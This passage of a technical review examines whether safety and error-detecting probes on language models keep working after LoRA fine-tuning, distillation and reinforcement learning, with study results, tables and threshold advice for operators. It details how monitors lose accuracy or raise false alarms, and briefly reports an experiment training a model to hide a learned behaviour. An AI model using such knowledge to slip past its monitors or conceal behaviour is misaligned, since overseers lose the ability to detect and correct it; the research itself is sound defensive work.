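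A similar explanation may apply to a disagreement over Qwen2.5 7B. Shire and Kim cite Das and Fioretto (2026) as finding that probes trained on the base model lost accuracy at most layers of the instruct version. But Shire and Kim's own harm probe had almost the same AUROC on both models. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a cut-off, so a shift in the scores could lower accuracy and leave AUROC almost unchanged. However, the two studies also probed for different things.

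In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many features, each active only occasionally. They argue that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but that their distribution changes. This could explain why scores would shift while rankings survive. If a feature that a probe relies on becomes stronger on all answers, every score rises by a similar amount, but if it becomes stronger only on some kinds of answer, the ranking changes too.

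On balance, the direction that a probe reads usually remains useful after post-training, but operators should expect to reset the threshold and the probability scale. For error probes in text-only models, it is reasonable to expect the direction to remain useful, but this still needs to be tested on graded answers.

### Where a monitor should read

The standard uncertainty probe reads the last generated token at the last layer. Laubrock's results suggest that this is one of the worst choices for a probe that has to keep working after the model is updated, since the losses were largest at the answer position in the upper layers. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle of the network, should hold up better. The top layers are best avoided even with averaging, because the largest loss Laubrock found at text positions, 0.54 in d′, was in the top layers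 of OLMo 2.

The transfer results of Du and colleagues and of Shrivastava and Holtzman fit this advice. Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes read the end of the sentence "This document describes", followed by a name, with no question after it. Du and colleagues' appendix says that the models read the bare statements while the direction was being fitted, so the last token belonged to the statement. (Their main text describes a prompt with worked examples that ends where the answer begins, in which case the good transfer would be more surprising.)

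Probing the tokens that a chat template inserts is also risky. Laubrock cites earlier comparisons of base and chat models in which much of what chat tuning adds was concentrated at those tokens. A probe on the last token of a formatted prompt usually reads one of them, and a new release may also change the template.

None of these studies tested the tokens of an answer as the model wrote it. Supervised tuning usually trains the model on the assistant's side of the conversation, so the hidden states of those tokens might change more than those at Laubrock's text positions, which were in the user's message. An operator could avoid this problem by giving the finished answer back to the model in a user message and averaging the hidden states over its tokens there. This requires another pass through the model, and the operator would have to train the probe on hidden states collected in the same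 way.

A position where a probe's accuracy changes little after an update is useful only if the probe also works well there now. Suppose an update would lower the AUROC of a probe on the last token from 0.85 to 0.72, and that of a probe on the averaged answer from 0.82 to 0.80. The second is the better choice for a team that can't retrain quickly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) treats retraining safety probes for every new model as normal practice, and a team that does this can use whichever probe works best on the current model. Neither choice ensures that an existing threshold will still work after an update. Shire and Kim's probes averaged over the whole prompt, and their false-alarm rates still rose up to fifteenfold.

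Operators can use a past update to measure how well probes hold up before the next update arrives. They train probes at several layers and positions on the previous release, apply them unchanged to the current release, and compare each with a probe refit on the current release, using the same graded answers. The past update should resemble the ones to come. For an operator who moves from one instruct release to the next, a test that goes from a base model to its instruct version would probably overstate how much the probes degrade, because most of the change between base and instruct comes from supervised tuning that both instruct releases have already had.

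## Adapters and further fine-tuning of a released model

Deployers most often update a released chat model by fine-tuning it on their own data, usually with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). On safety tasks, this often damages both the ranking and the threshold of a frozen probe, although refitting the probe recovers most of the loss. Output probabilities and repeated samples have remained more reliable. In the most direct study of wrong answers, most of these signals ranked errors better after fine-tuning.

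### How a small weight change moves a probe's score

LoRA's low-rank addition BA usually comes with a fixed scaling factor s, so the new matrix is W + sBA. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) writes s as α/r, with r the adapter's rank and α a constant that the developer chooses. In the simplest case, the rank is 1 and the matrix writes straight into the hidden state that the probe reads. B is then a single column b, and A a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds s(a·x)b to the hidden state. If w is the probe's weights and x is the average input m plus a remainder u, the probe's score changes by

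s(w·b)(a·m) + s(w·b)(a·u)

The part with m is the same for every answer, so it moves scores past the threshold without changing their order. The part with u differs between answers, so it can change the order. If w·b is zero, the score doesn't change, however large the update is.

In the earlier worked example, correct answers score N(0,1) and wrong ones N(2,1). If the common part is 0.8 and the other part is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, false alarms rise from 1% to 8.6%, while AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.90. If a·u also tends to differ between right and wrong answers, the gap between the two groups widens or narrows.

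Adapters can have large effects even though they are small compared with the weights. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) measured adapters trained on quantized 7-billion-parameter models and found that the average update was 6% to 8% as large as the matrix it modified, but that these updates acted mostly along a few directions. Suppose a weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096 and stretches every direction by a factor of 1. Its size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 64. An update 7.7% as large has a size of 4.9. If that update is spread evenly over 16 directions, it stretches each by a factor of 1.2, which is more than W does.

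### Frozen safety probes after LoRA

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. None of the four monitors detects wrong answers:

- The harmfulness monitor flags harmful prompts.
- The privacy monitor flags prompts that contain personal information.
- The refusal monitor separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, using XSTest.
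- The high-stakes monitor separates artificial prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about trivial ones.

For every model and monitor, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, each on a different 85% of the training prompts. Each probe is a logistic regression on the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after twelve kinds of update to the model. Five were forms of quantization, and three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusals and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the weights, and the last was an adapter trained on a quantized model.

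A cell is one probe after one update. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 cells in the full design. The other 360 are missing because three of the quantized formats were unavailable for Gemma. A cell has a big drop if AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and an operational failure if AUROC ends below 0.70. Only probes that started with an AUROC of 0.75 or above count.

Across the 720 cells with a LoRA adapter, the median change in AUROC was −0.037. Of these cells, 43% had a big drop and 13.75% had an operational failure, whereas quantization alone rarely caused a big drop. Merging the adapters gave almost identical results, as expected, because merging only computes W + sBA in advance.

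The 43% is less certain than Duan's 95% interval of 40% to 47% suggests. The interval treats the 720 cells as independent, but they come from only six trained adapters, three for each model. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024.

These losses are also much larger than those in the public updates that Shire and Kim tested, where AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 at the chosen layer. The choice of layer and token probably explains part of the difference. Duan pooled six layers and read the last token, while Shire and Kim used the layer with the best AUROC and averaged over tokens. Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.106 AUROC at other layers, and one update lowered AUROC by 0.048 when the probes read the last token.

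### Why some probes suffer more

Duan's published rates for each monitor combine all twelve updates. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 big drops and none of the failures, so subtracting the quantization cells gives a close estimate for fine-tuning alone. This estimate counts the adapter trained on a quantized model as fine-tuning.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Failures, fine-tuning only |
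| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 0.85 | 57% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 28–31% | 6% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

Part of this spread comes from the definition of a big drop. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, a probe that starts at an AUROC of 0.85 loses 0.05 when the classes move about a fifth closer together. A probe that starts at 0.99 has to lose about a third of its separation for the same drop. The privacy probes were nevertheless more fragile when measured by separation between the classes. Their median change over all updates corresponds to a 31% loss of separation, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

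Duan suggests that fine-tuning more easily displaces narrow features, such as the presence of a phone number, than broad ones such as harmfulness. Some of the adapters were also trained on text containing personal information, but that can't be the main reason the privacy probes got worse, because in a smaller set of tests their AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three fine-tuning updates.

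Error probes often start with an AUROC closer to the privacy probes' than to the refusal probes', so a small drop would take them below 0.70.

The refusal probes' stability doesn't carry over to other adapters, even on the same model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated the XSTest task on Qwen2.5 7B at the same six layers. After they trained a LoRA adapter on just 256 examples about refusals, ordinary frozen probes lost 0.081 AUROC on average, and 0.097 on the 3B version of the model.

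AUROC also understates the damage at strict thresholds. For Duan's harmfulness probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 over all updates, but the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. This drop in detection remains even when the threshold is reset after the update.

### What a refit probe recovers

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that median, a probe that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to about 0.848. The signal therefore usually survives fine-tuning, and the frozen probe does worse because its direction is outdated. The median doesn't rule out poor recovery in some cells, though. In the run of reinforcement learning on code that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, refitting regained only about half of the loss.

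Duan also compared probes on the model's response with probes on the prompt, a check that matters more for uncertainty monitors because they usually read the answer. In 12 cells, the response probes lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the main benchmark, which reads only prompts, may understate the loss for a monitor that reads answers.

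### Training data mattered more than training length

Shire and Kim also trained LoRA adapters on the base (non-chat) version of Mistral 7B. They used three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. They trained on each for 25, 100 and 400 steps, then applied their frozen harm probe with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate.

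With Alpaca, the false-alarm rate missed its target by an average factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across layers, and even at the worst layer the interval was consistent with no change. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the average factor was about 10 after 25 steps and 5 after 100 steps. With HH-harmless, it was about 14 after 25 steps and 7 after 100.

They also measured how the adapters moved the scores. For each run, they took the average hidden state of the harmless prompts before and after training, then calculated the length of the shift in standard deviations and its cosine with the probe's direction. The last column shows the product of the two, which is the distance moved along that direction.

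| Training data | Steps | Change in detection rate | Length of shift | Cosine with probe | Shift along probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 25 | +0.04 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 100 | +0.03 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 |
| Alpaca | 400 | +0.03 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | +0.27 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | +0.11 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | +0.19 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 |
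| HH-harmless | 25 | +0.38 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | +0.22 | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.3 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | +0.21 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 |

All nine shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction. A cosine of 0.059 means only 0.3% of the squared length lies along that direction, but the shifts were so long that this was enough to affect detection. Among the six safety runs, the detection rate tended to rise more when the shift along the probe's direction was larger. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also moved the hidden states a long way, but in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

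Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. Training data that teaches a model to hedge or say "I don't know" could pose an equivalent risk for an error probe, though neither Duan nor Shire and Kim tested this.

For all three datasets, the damage was largest after 25 steps, when the model had seen only about 400 examples. This contradicted the prediction that the damage would grow with training. An operator therefore can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. Each dataset had only one training seed, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

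The HH-harmless runs trained on some of the test data. Shire and Kim removed conversations whose opening prompt appeared in the test data, but test items remained in later user turns. By 400 steps, the adapter had trained on 763 test items, including about 6% of the harmful test prompts. Removing the overlapping items from the test didn't change the conclusion. Alpaca and PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap with the test data, so the comparison between them is cleaner evidence.

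Duan's criteria would have missed most of this damage. At the chosen layer, no run counted as stale on average, and the median change in AUROC was −0.009. Across all layers tested, a rule based on those criteria flagged 4% of the damaged cells. The estimated-rate check flagged 96% of them and cleared 99% of the undamaged cells.

### Truth probes on fine-tuned chat models

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on a property closer to correctness. They taught chat models four unusual behaviours, such as self-promotion, by training LoRA adapters on invented documents. They trained truth probes on the original models, using 1,600 true and false statements about unrelated subjects such as cities and Spanish words, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models.

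With the chat template and no system prompt, the average AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.982 to 0.939 for Llama 3.3 70B. The original models had a perfect AUROC on the bare statements, which suggests that the test reused the probe's training statements. The losses on new statements could be larger.

The result depended heavily on what the adapter learned. For Qwen3, AUROC was 0.930 after training on self-promotion but 0.835 after training on unwarranted optimism. Raising the optimism adapter's rank to 256 lowered AUROC only a little further, to 0.813. When Nutter and colleagues put a fixed tag in front of every training document, the average AUROC stayed at 0.970, probably because the adapter then changed the model's behaviour mainly after that tag.

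More training didn't always make the probe worse here either. A second round of supervised training, on chat transcripts that taught Qwen3 to hide its new behaviour, brought the probe's average score back up from 0.899 to 0.949.

### Detecting wrong answers after fine-tuning

None of the adapter studies above tested whether a probe can detect the tuned model's own wrong answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* whether fine-tuning makes such errors easier to detect. They tuned three small instruct models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of short questions: NQ-Open and TriviaQA, which test what the model remembers, and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They used LoRA and two of its variants, with 2,500 training examples per dataset, and a judge model graded the answers.

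Accuracy rose by at most 6 percentage points, and by less than 2 on SQuAD. The changes in AUROC were often larger. The table shows only the LoRA results, averaged over the three models.

| Signal | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.77 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.72 |
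| Average token entropy | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| Probe, refit after tuning | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

Fine-tuning all the weights also improved semantic entropy and the whole-answer probability for every model and dataset, so the gains don't come from the adapters' low rank.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a new probe on each tuned model instead of reusing a frozen one, which would probably have done worse. They also selected the probe's layer again, and for Llama on SQuAD it moved from layer 23 to layer 14 with one of the variants. On NQ-Open, AUROC fell in all nine combinations of model and adapter method, even with the refit probes. This differs from Duan's near-complete recovery, possibly because fine-tuning changes which answers are wrong but not which prompts are harmful.

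A refit probe can also improve a lot. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on 1,000 correct text continuations raised a refit probe's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.89. The probe detects text that contradicts a source document, so its labels describe the text, and fine-tuning the model did not change them.

Before fine-tuning, the probe was the best of the five signals on every dataset. Afterwards, the whole-answer probability was clearly better than the probe on NQ-Open and slightly better on TriviaQA. An operator whose refit probe performs worse than expected should therefore compare it with the simpler signals on the tuned model before collecting more labels.

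These results don't show that a threshold chosen before fine-tuning still works afterward. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold, they set it at each model's own median score. Fine-tuning also made the answers shorter, which changes the scale of some scores. On NQ-Open, Llama's average answer went from 11.9 tokens to 5.3. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the probability of an answer of average length would rise from 0.29 to 0.57. A monitor that flags answers below 0.4 would flag that answer before fine-tuning but not after, even though the model was no more certain of any token.

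### Do more uniform answers explain the gains?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more uniform answers, which they measure by the standard deviation of answer length. To separate the effect of uniformity from that of the change in weights, they prompted the original Llama model with examples of short answers.

| Dataset | Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Mean length | Standard deviation of length | AUROC of semantic entropy |
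| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ-Open | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| NQ-Open | Original with example answers | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open | LoRA | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| NQ-Open | Full fine-tuning | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | Original with example answers | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | LoRA | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | Full fine-tuning | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
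| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | Original with example answers | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD | LoRA | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | Full fine-tuning | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.78 |

The prompt made answer lengths more uniform only on SQuAD, and semantic entropy improved only on that dataset, which fits the explanation. But SQuAD is also the only dataset where the prompt shortened the answers much, so the experiment can't separate the effect of uniform length from the effect of short length. On NQ-Open, the prompt nearly doubled the standard deviation of answer length, so it is a poor control for a change that reduced that deviation.

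Length also can't be the whole explanation. On NQ-Open and TriviaQA, LoRA and full fine-tuning left the same standard deviation in answer length, yet full fine-tuning improved semantic entropy almost twice as much. That standard deviation compares answers to different questions, while semantic entropy depends on whether ten answers to the same question agree in meaning. Length is a better explanation for whole-answer probability, which penalises long answers directly. But perplexity, which corrects for length, also improved on all three datasets.

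Refusals may account for part of the gain on NQ-Open. The original Llama model declined 106 of the 1,805 questions and the LoRA-tuned model only 3. Hu, Zhang and colleagues excluded refusals, so the tuned model was tested on about a hundred questions that the original model was not. If the original model had about 1,000 wrong answers, and the tuned model got all the extra questions wrong with very high semantic entropy, those questions alone would raise AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.73. Refusals can't explain the gain on SQuAD, where the models almost never refused.

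A better test would count the distinct meanings among the sampled answers to each question, before and after tuning, using only questions that both models answered. Without that test, uniform formatting remains a plausible partial cause. The results still show that semantic entropy can keep working, and even improve, when a model's answers become less varied, but they cover only short factual answers and fine-tuning on the same kind of question as the test.

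### Reading answers with the adapter switched off

Unlike other kinds of training, LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so operators can generate the answer with the adapter on, then switch it off and run the original model over the finished text. For any given text, the hidden states then exactly match those of the model the old probe was trained on. This requires one more pass through the model, and an operator who has merged the adapter into the weights needs a separate copy of the originals.

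Probes transferred well between models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, which suggests that a probe can work on text its own model didn't write. But the original model lacks any facts added by fine-tuning, so its probe may flag correct answers about, for example, a company's new products. The tuned model's answers may also differ in style and length, which can shift the probe's scores. The threshold therefore still needs to be tested on graded answers from the tuned model.

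## Distillation and reinforcement learning for reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before its answer. Developers train one either on a stronger model's reasoning, which is called distillation, or by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Distillation changes the hidden states much more than reinforcement learning does, yet frozen harm probes ranked requests about as well after distillation as before. Reinforcement learning can leave hidden states almost unchanged, but it tends to raise the model's confidence. There appears to be no published test of a frozen error probe before and after either kind of training.

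### How the two routes move the weights

DeepSeek's R1 family includes both models trained by reinforcement learning and models trained by distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. It made the smaller R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen models.

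Supervised tuning changes most of a model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes far fewer, in some cases only 5%, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). The same sparsity appeared with seven algorithms, including GRPO and DPO. It also appeared in supervised tuning on a model's own accepted answers, so the source of the training text may matter more than the type of loss. Text that the model wrote itself is already likely under its current weights, so training on it changes them less.

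Some of the sparsity may come from rounding, because *Sparsity Curse* (2026) counts changed weights in bfloat16, where a weight has to move by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its value before the stored number changes. The paper also shows that supervised tuning changes the output matrix significantly, while reinforcement learning does not. After distillation, the output probabilities can therefore shift in ways that a probe on the hidden states can't detect.

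The two kinds of training also change each weight matrix in different directions. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), freezing the weights that dominate a matrix's main directions barely affected reinforcement learning, while training only those weights slowed it down. *Sparsity Curse* adds that separate reinforcement-learning runs change the weights in unrelated directions, whereas supervised runs share some directions. Testing a probe on one reinforcement-learning update therefore may not show how the next will affect it.

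### Harm probes on distilled models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, the R1-Distill model and the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a Python process and killing a person. Each probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data.

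Tsatsos measured how far each successor had moved by finding the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt in both models and calculating the angle between the two directions.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
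| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The angle by which distillation rotates a safety direction doesn't predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to safety.

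The test can't rule out moderate losses. For the distilled models, the lower ends of the 95% intervals run from −0.006 to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. A second test set of 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmful and harmless-but-alarming requests, gave similar results. AUROC on the distilled models changed by −0.015 to +0.042. But the probes started much lower on this set, at 0.67 to 0.84, and a classifier that used only the text reached 0.64.

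### Why rotation need not hurt

Suppose hidden states have just two coordinates. In the base model, unsafe prompts lie 2 units to the right of safe ones on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its AUROC is 0.92, as in the earlier example.

If distillation adds a vertical gap of 1.4 and leaves the horizontal gap alone, the direction between the two averages turns by 35°. The horizontal scores don't change, so the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.92. If the gap instead kept its length of 2 and turned by 35°, its horizontal part would shrink to 1.64 and AUROC would fall to 0.88. An operator can't distinguish these cases by the angle, because it is the same in both.

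The angle does help compare a frozen probe with a refit one. In the first case, the refit probe can also use the vertical gap. If the vertical standard deviation is also 1, the refit probe has a separation of √(2² + 1.4²) = 2.44, and the frozen probe keeps 2/2.44 = 0.82 of it, which is cos 35°. The simple model used earlier for OLMo 3's probe directions gives the same result. If hidden states vary equally in all directions, the share of the separation that the frozen probe keeps is the cosine of the angle.

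If the vertical standard deviation were 3 instead, the vertical gap would be of little use. The refit probe's separation would be only 2.05, and the frozen probe would keep 97% of it.

Tsatsos converted AUROC into separation with the d′ formula that Laubrock also uses, then compared the share of separation that remained on the distilled models with this prediction. The fourth column below shows the prediction converted back into an AUROC.

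| Base model | Share predicted by cos(angle) | Share measured | AUROC if rotation were the only loss | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refit probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

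All four probes kept more than predicted from the angle, possibly because part of the rotation lay in directions the probes don't use. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because only the first model's excess is larger than its margin of error, and on the chat models two of the four probes kept slightly less than predicted.

The refit probes also show why a frozen probe's score can rise after an update. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor scored higher on it than the base model's probe did on the base model. Post-training had made the two groups easier to separate, and the frozen probe benefited from some of that improvement.

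### What the transfer results leave out

Tsatsos's thresholds transferred less well to the distilled models than the rankings did. At the default threshold, where the probe estimates a 50% chance of harm, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. False alarms rose while AUROC hardly changed, as in Shire and Kim's public updates.

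The thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, even when the model hadn't been updated.

All the prompts were raw text without a chat template, and the probes read them before the model had written anything. An uncertainty monitor for a reasoning model would usually read during or after the reasoning, and that difference probably matters a lot. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from the Qwen2.5 7B series, including an R1-Distill model, and trained a new probe on each to predict the correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the question. Post-training usually improved this probe by less than 5 percentage points, although it improved the models' written answers by as much as 54. Most of what reasoning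 training changes shows up only once the model starts to write, so good transfer on the prompt is weak evidence that a probe reading the answer will also transfer.

### Reinforcement learning from a base model

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested a public checkpoint of each base model that had been further trained with reinforcement learning alone. On XSTest prompts, these checkpoints' hidden states had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, an angle of at most about 1°. For the distilled models, the cosines were 0.79 to 0.96, or 16° to 38°. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on the reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Tsatsos dropped them from the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

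Other reinforcement learning runs have larger effects. In the OLMo 3 run on code rewards, a frozen probe's accuracy fell by 0.150. Ravulapalli and Chadha used the run's public intermediate checkpoints to track the model's own answers over 2,400 training steps. With ten name–task pairs in the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a refit probe showed no clear trend. With 300 trials per checkpoint, that fall is about two standard errors if the trials are independent. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, and in their other comparison the refit probe lost some accuracy.

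Differences in the test, as well as in the training, may explain the contrast with Tsatsos's checkpoints. Picking one task out of 25 from a single token's hidden state is harder than separating two groups of prompts, so that test is more sensitive to small changes.

If the result is right, reinforcement learning can make a model answer wrongly more often without removing the correct answer from its hidden states. Pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer restored part of the lost accuracy, which supports this reading. An operator could then raise an alarm whenever the probe's answer differs from the model's. This would work only where the possible answers are known in advance, and the probe would have to be refit to the current model.

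### Confidence after reinforcement learning

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with thinking mode off. They measured confidence from token probabilities before and after training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 85% → 90% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AMC 2023 | 63% → 76% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
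| AMC 2024 | 49% → 64% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
| AIME 2024 | 28% → 43% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20% → 29% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.796 → 0.742 |

ECE fell on every benchmark because the model got more answers right. AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks, and its average over all five fell by 0.027. (The paper's summary row shows a larger fall, from 0.796 to 0.749, but 0.796 doesn't match the average of the five benchmarks.) AUROC rose on three sets of programming problems, though Ma and colleagues don't specify which confidence signal they used there. The effect on ranking therefore looks small and depends on the task.

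The scale of the scores changed much more. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A threshold of 0.80 was one standard deviation below the average before training and almost six below it afterwards. A monitor with that threshold would nearly stop raising alarms, even though the model still got most of the AIME problems wrong.

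These confidence figures are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Ma and colleagues say the curve is from AIME 2024, where a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 43% would require an ECE of at least 0.55. They report 0.370 in the table, so the curve and the table must use different questions or different definitions.

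If confidence here means the geometric average of the token probabilities, the average surprise per token, −ln(confidence), would have dropped from 0.13 to 0.02 as confidence rose. This gives a rough estimate of the change in token entropy, because average surprise equals entropy in expectation for text sampled at temperature 1. Neither Ma and colleagues nor the other calibration studies of reinforcement learning described here report the AUROC of token entropy before and after training.

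Putting all the probability on a single chain of reasoning is one of the best solutions under an accuracy reward, but the reward doesn't require it. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that it does, but the proof doesn't establish this, because if two different chains both lead to the right answer, a model that writes each of them half the time earns the same full reward as a model that always writes the first. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding by Karouzos and colleagues that OLMo 3 checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

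Calibration can also improve on the training task while getting worse elsewhere. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), GRPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3 4B Instruct from 0.169 to 0.132 on AIME 2025. But on GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions outside the training domain, it raised ECE from 0.218 to 0.272 even though accuracy improved. The same pattern appeared in a 7B R1-Distill model. An operator who checked calibration only on mathematics would wrongly conclude that training had improved calibration overall.

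### Distilled students and their teachers

No published study appears to compare an R1-Distill model's calibration with that of both its teacher and its base model. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, including R1 but none of its distilled students, and R1 didn't provide valid token probabilities. The available results cover other kinds of student models.

Supervised tuning alone can leave the student worse calibrated than the teacher. In *GenRecal* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, the teacher had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11, and a student trained only with supervised tuning had an ECE of 0.21. That student's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.71, compared with 0.55 for the teacher. A student that also learned to match the teacher's internal features had an ECE of 0.13. It also made fewer errors, which accounts for some of the improvement.

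A student can also be better calibrated than its teacher. *DecisionRank* (2026) distilled models that rank search results, with each student producing its own rankings during training, and the students had lower ECE than their teachers. But ranking two documents is very different from answering a question, so this result is weak evidence about error monitors.

When the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies a target for each token, the student takes on the teacher's hesitations. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks at the points where a reasoning model might write "wait" and start checking its work. The study fitted the change in a DeepSeek student's log-odds of doing so to the teacher's log-odds and the student's old ones. The result was close to

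change ≈ 0.90 × teacher − 0.88 × old student

and it explained 94% of the variation. The student had moved about nine tenths of the way to the teacher. Since this kind of training ignores whether answers are correct, the student may learn to hesitate over questions that are hard for the teacher, and sail through questions that only the student finds hard. A monitor based on token entropy would then miss those errors, although no one has tested this directly.

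An overconfident teacher's probabilities make poor training targets. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher with an average confidence of 74.5% and an accuracy of 44.7%. Students trained on the outputs of probes that read the teacher's hidden states were better calibrated than students trained on the teacher's own probabilities.

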